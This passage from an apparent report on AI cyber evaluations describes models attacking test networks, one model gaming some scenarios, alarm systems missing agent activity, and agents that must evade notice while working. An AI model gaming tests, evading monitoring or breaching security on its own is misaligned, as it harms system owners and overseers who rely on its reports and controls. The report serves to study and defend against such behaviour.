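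Checking the findings took more effort. When a model only read the source code, it produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers could tell which were serious. Results were more reliable when a model could test its ideas on the running system. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of this activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials.

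Closing a route for good helps defenders more as agents become more skilled, because it stops every later agent from using that route, while adding steps only helps until agents can manage the longer version. But defenders have to find every route, because an attacker needs only one.

Defenders may also get a head start, because the companies that train the most capable models can restrict who uses them. The institute found in mid-2026 that the leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders have that long to find and close routes before anyone can use similarly skilled models without the same restrictions.

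More capable models may also be less willing to get around safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through Zero Energy every time, gamed only 0.8% of Gray Swan's scenarios. Its developers evidently raised its skill without raising its rate of cheating there. This is less reassuring for downloadable models, because people who download them can often easily undo the training that makes them refuse harmful requests.

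### Finding a route on request

Researchers told the models in the institute's tests to attack, so the results measure whether a model can find and use a route when it is looking for one. They don't measure how often a model doing an ordinary job would think of looking, or would go ahead if it did.

Many circumvention plans are hard to find because they must meet several goals at once, such as finishing a job without anyone noticing. An attacker in a test is also free of this constraint. The institute's earlier networks didn't penalize setting off alarms, so a plan that is shallow for an attacker following instructions may be deeper for an agent that must appear to work normally.

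A model's failure to do something when instructed is more informative about its unprompted behaviour than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy even when that was its whole task, so it would have been very unlikely to do so while working on something else. The two Astra models did get through, so we can't infer the same about them, but their success is compatible with almost any rate of unprompted attempts, including zero.
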